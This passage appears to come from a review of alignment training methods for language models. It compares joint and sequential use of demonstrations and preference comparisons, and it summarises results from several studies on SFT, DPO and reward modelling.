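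In experiments with smaller models, joint training beat the standard sequence when both used 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. Since both methods had both types of data, the difference came from how they used it. *SRFT* (2025) similarly found that, for reasoning tasks, combining fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one stage was more efficient than doing them in sequence.

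The demonstrations for the smaller models were preferred responses from a comparison dataset. A preferred response is only the better of two and may not be a good example to imitate. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that fine-tuning only on the preferred responses in another comparison dataset did worse than DPO on every measure reported for two models. At the widest gap, fine-tuning had a win rate of 1.74%, compared with 16.77% for DPO.

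Learning a reward can help even without a second type of feedback. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025), Zeng and colleagues took a language model already fine-tuned on a set of demonstrations and used the same demonstrations to train a reward model, treating each one as better than the language model's own response. After two rounds, the language model's score on a conversation test rose from 5.37 to 6.60. This involved no new human feedback, so some of the benefit of joint training may come from using demonstrations more effectively rather than from the comparisons.

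*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) used human judges to test whether adding comparisons to demonstrations improves a model. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations beat the original model in 51.3% of judgments and lost in 14.4%. Further training on comparisons with DPO improved some responses and made others worse. It seemed to help a little more overall, but the difference was not statistically conclusive in 450 judgments on 150 prompts. The demonstrations may already have taught the model most of what the comparisons could, but a test of this size could also have missed a modest benefit.
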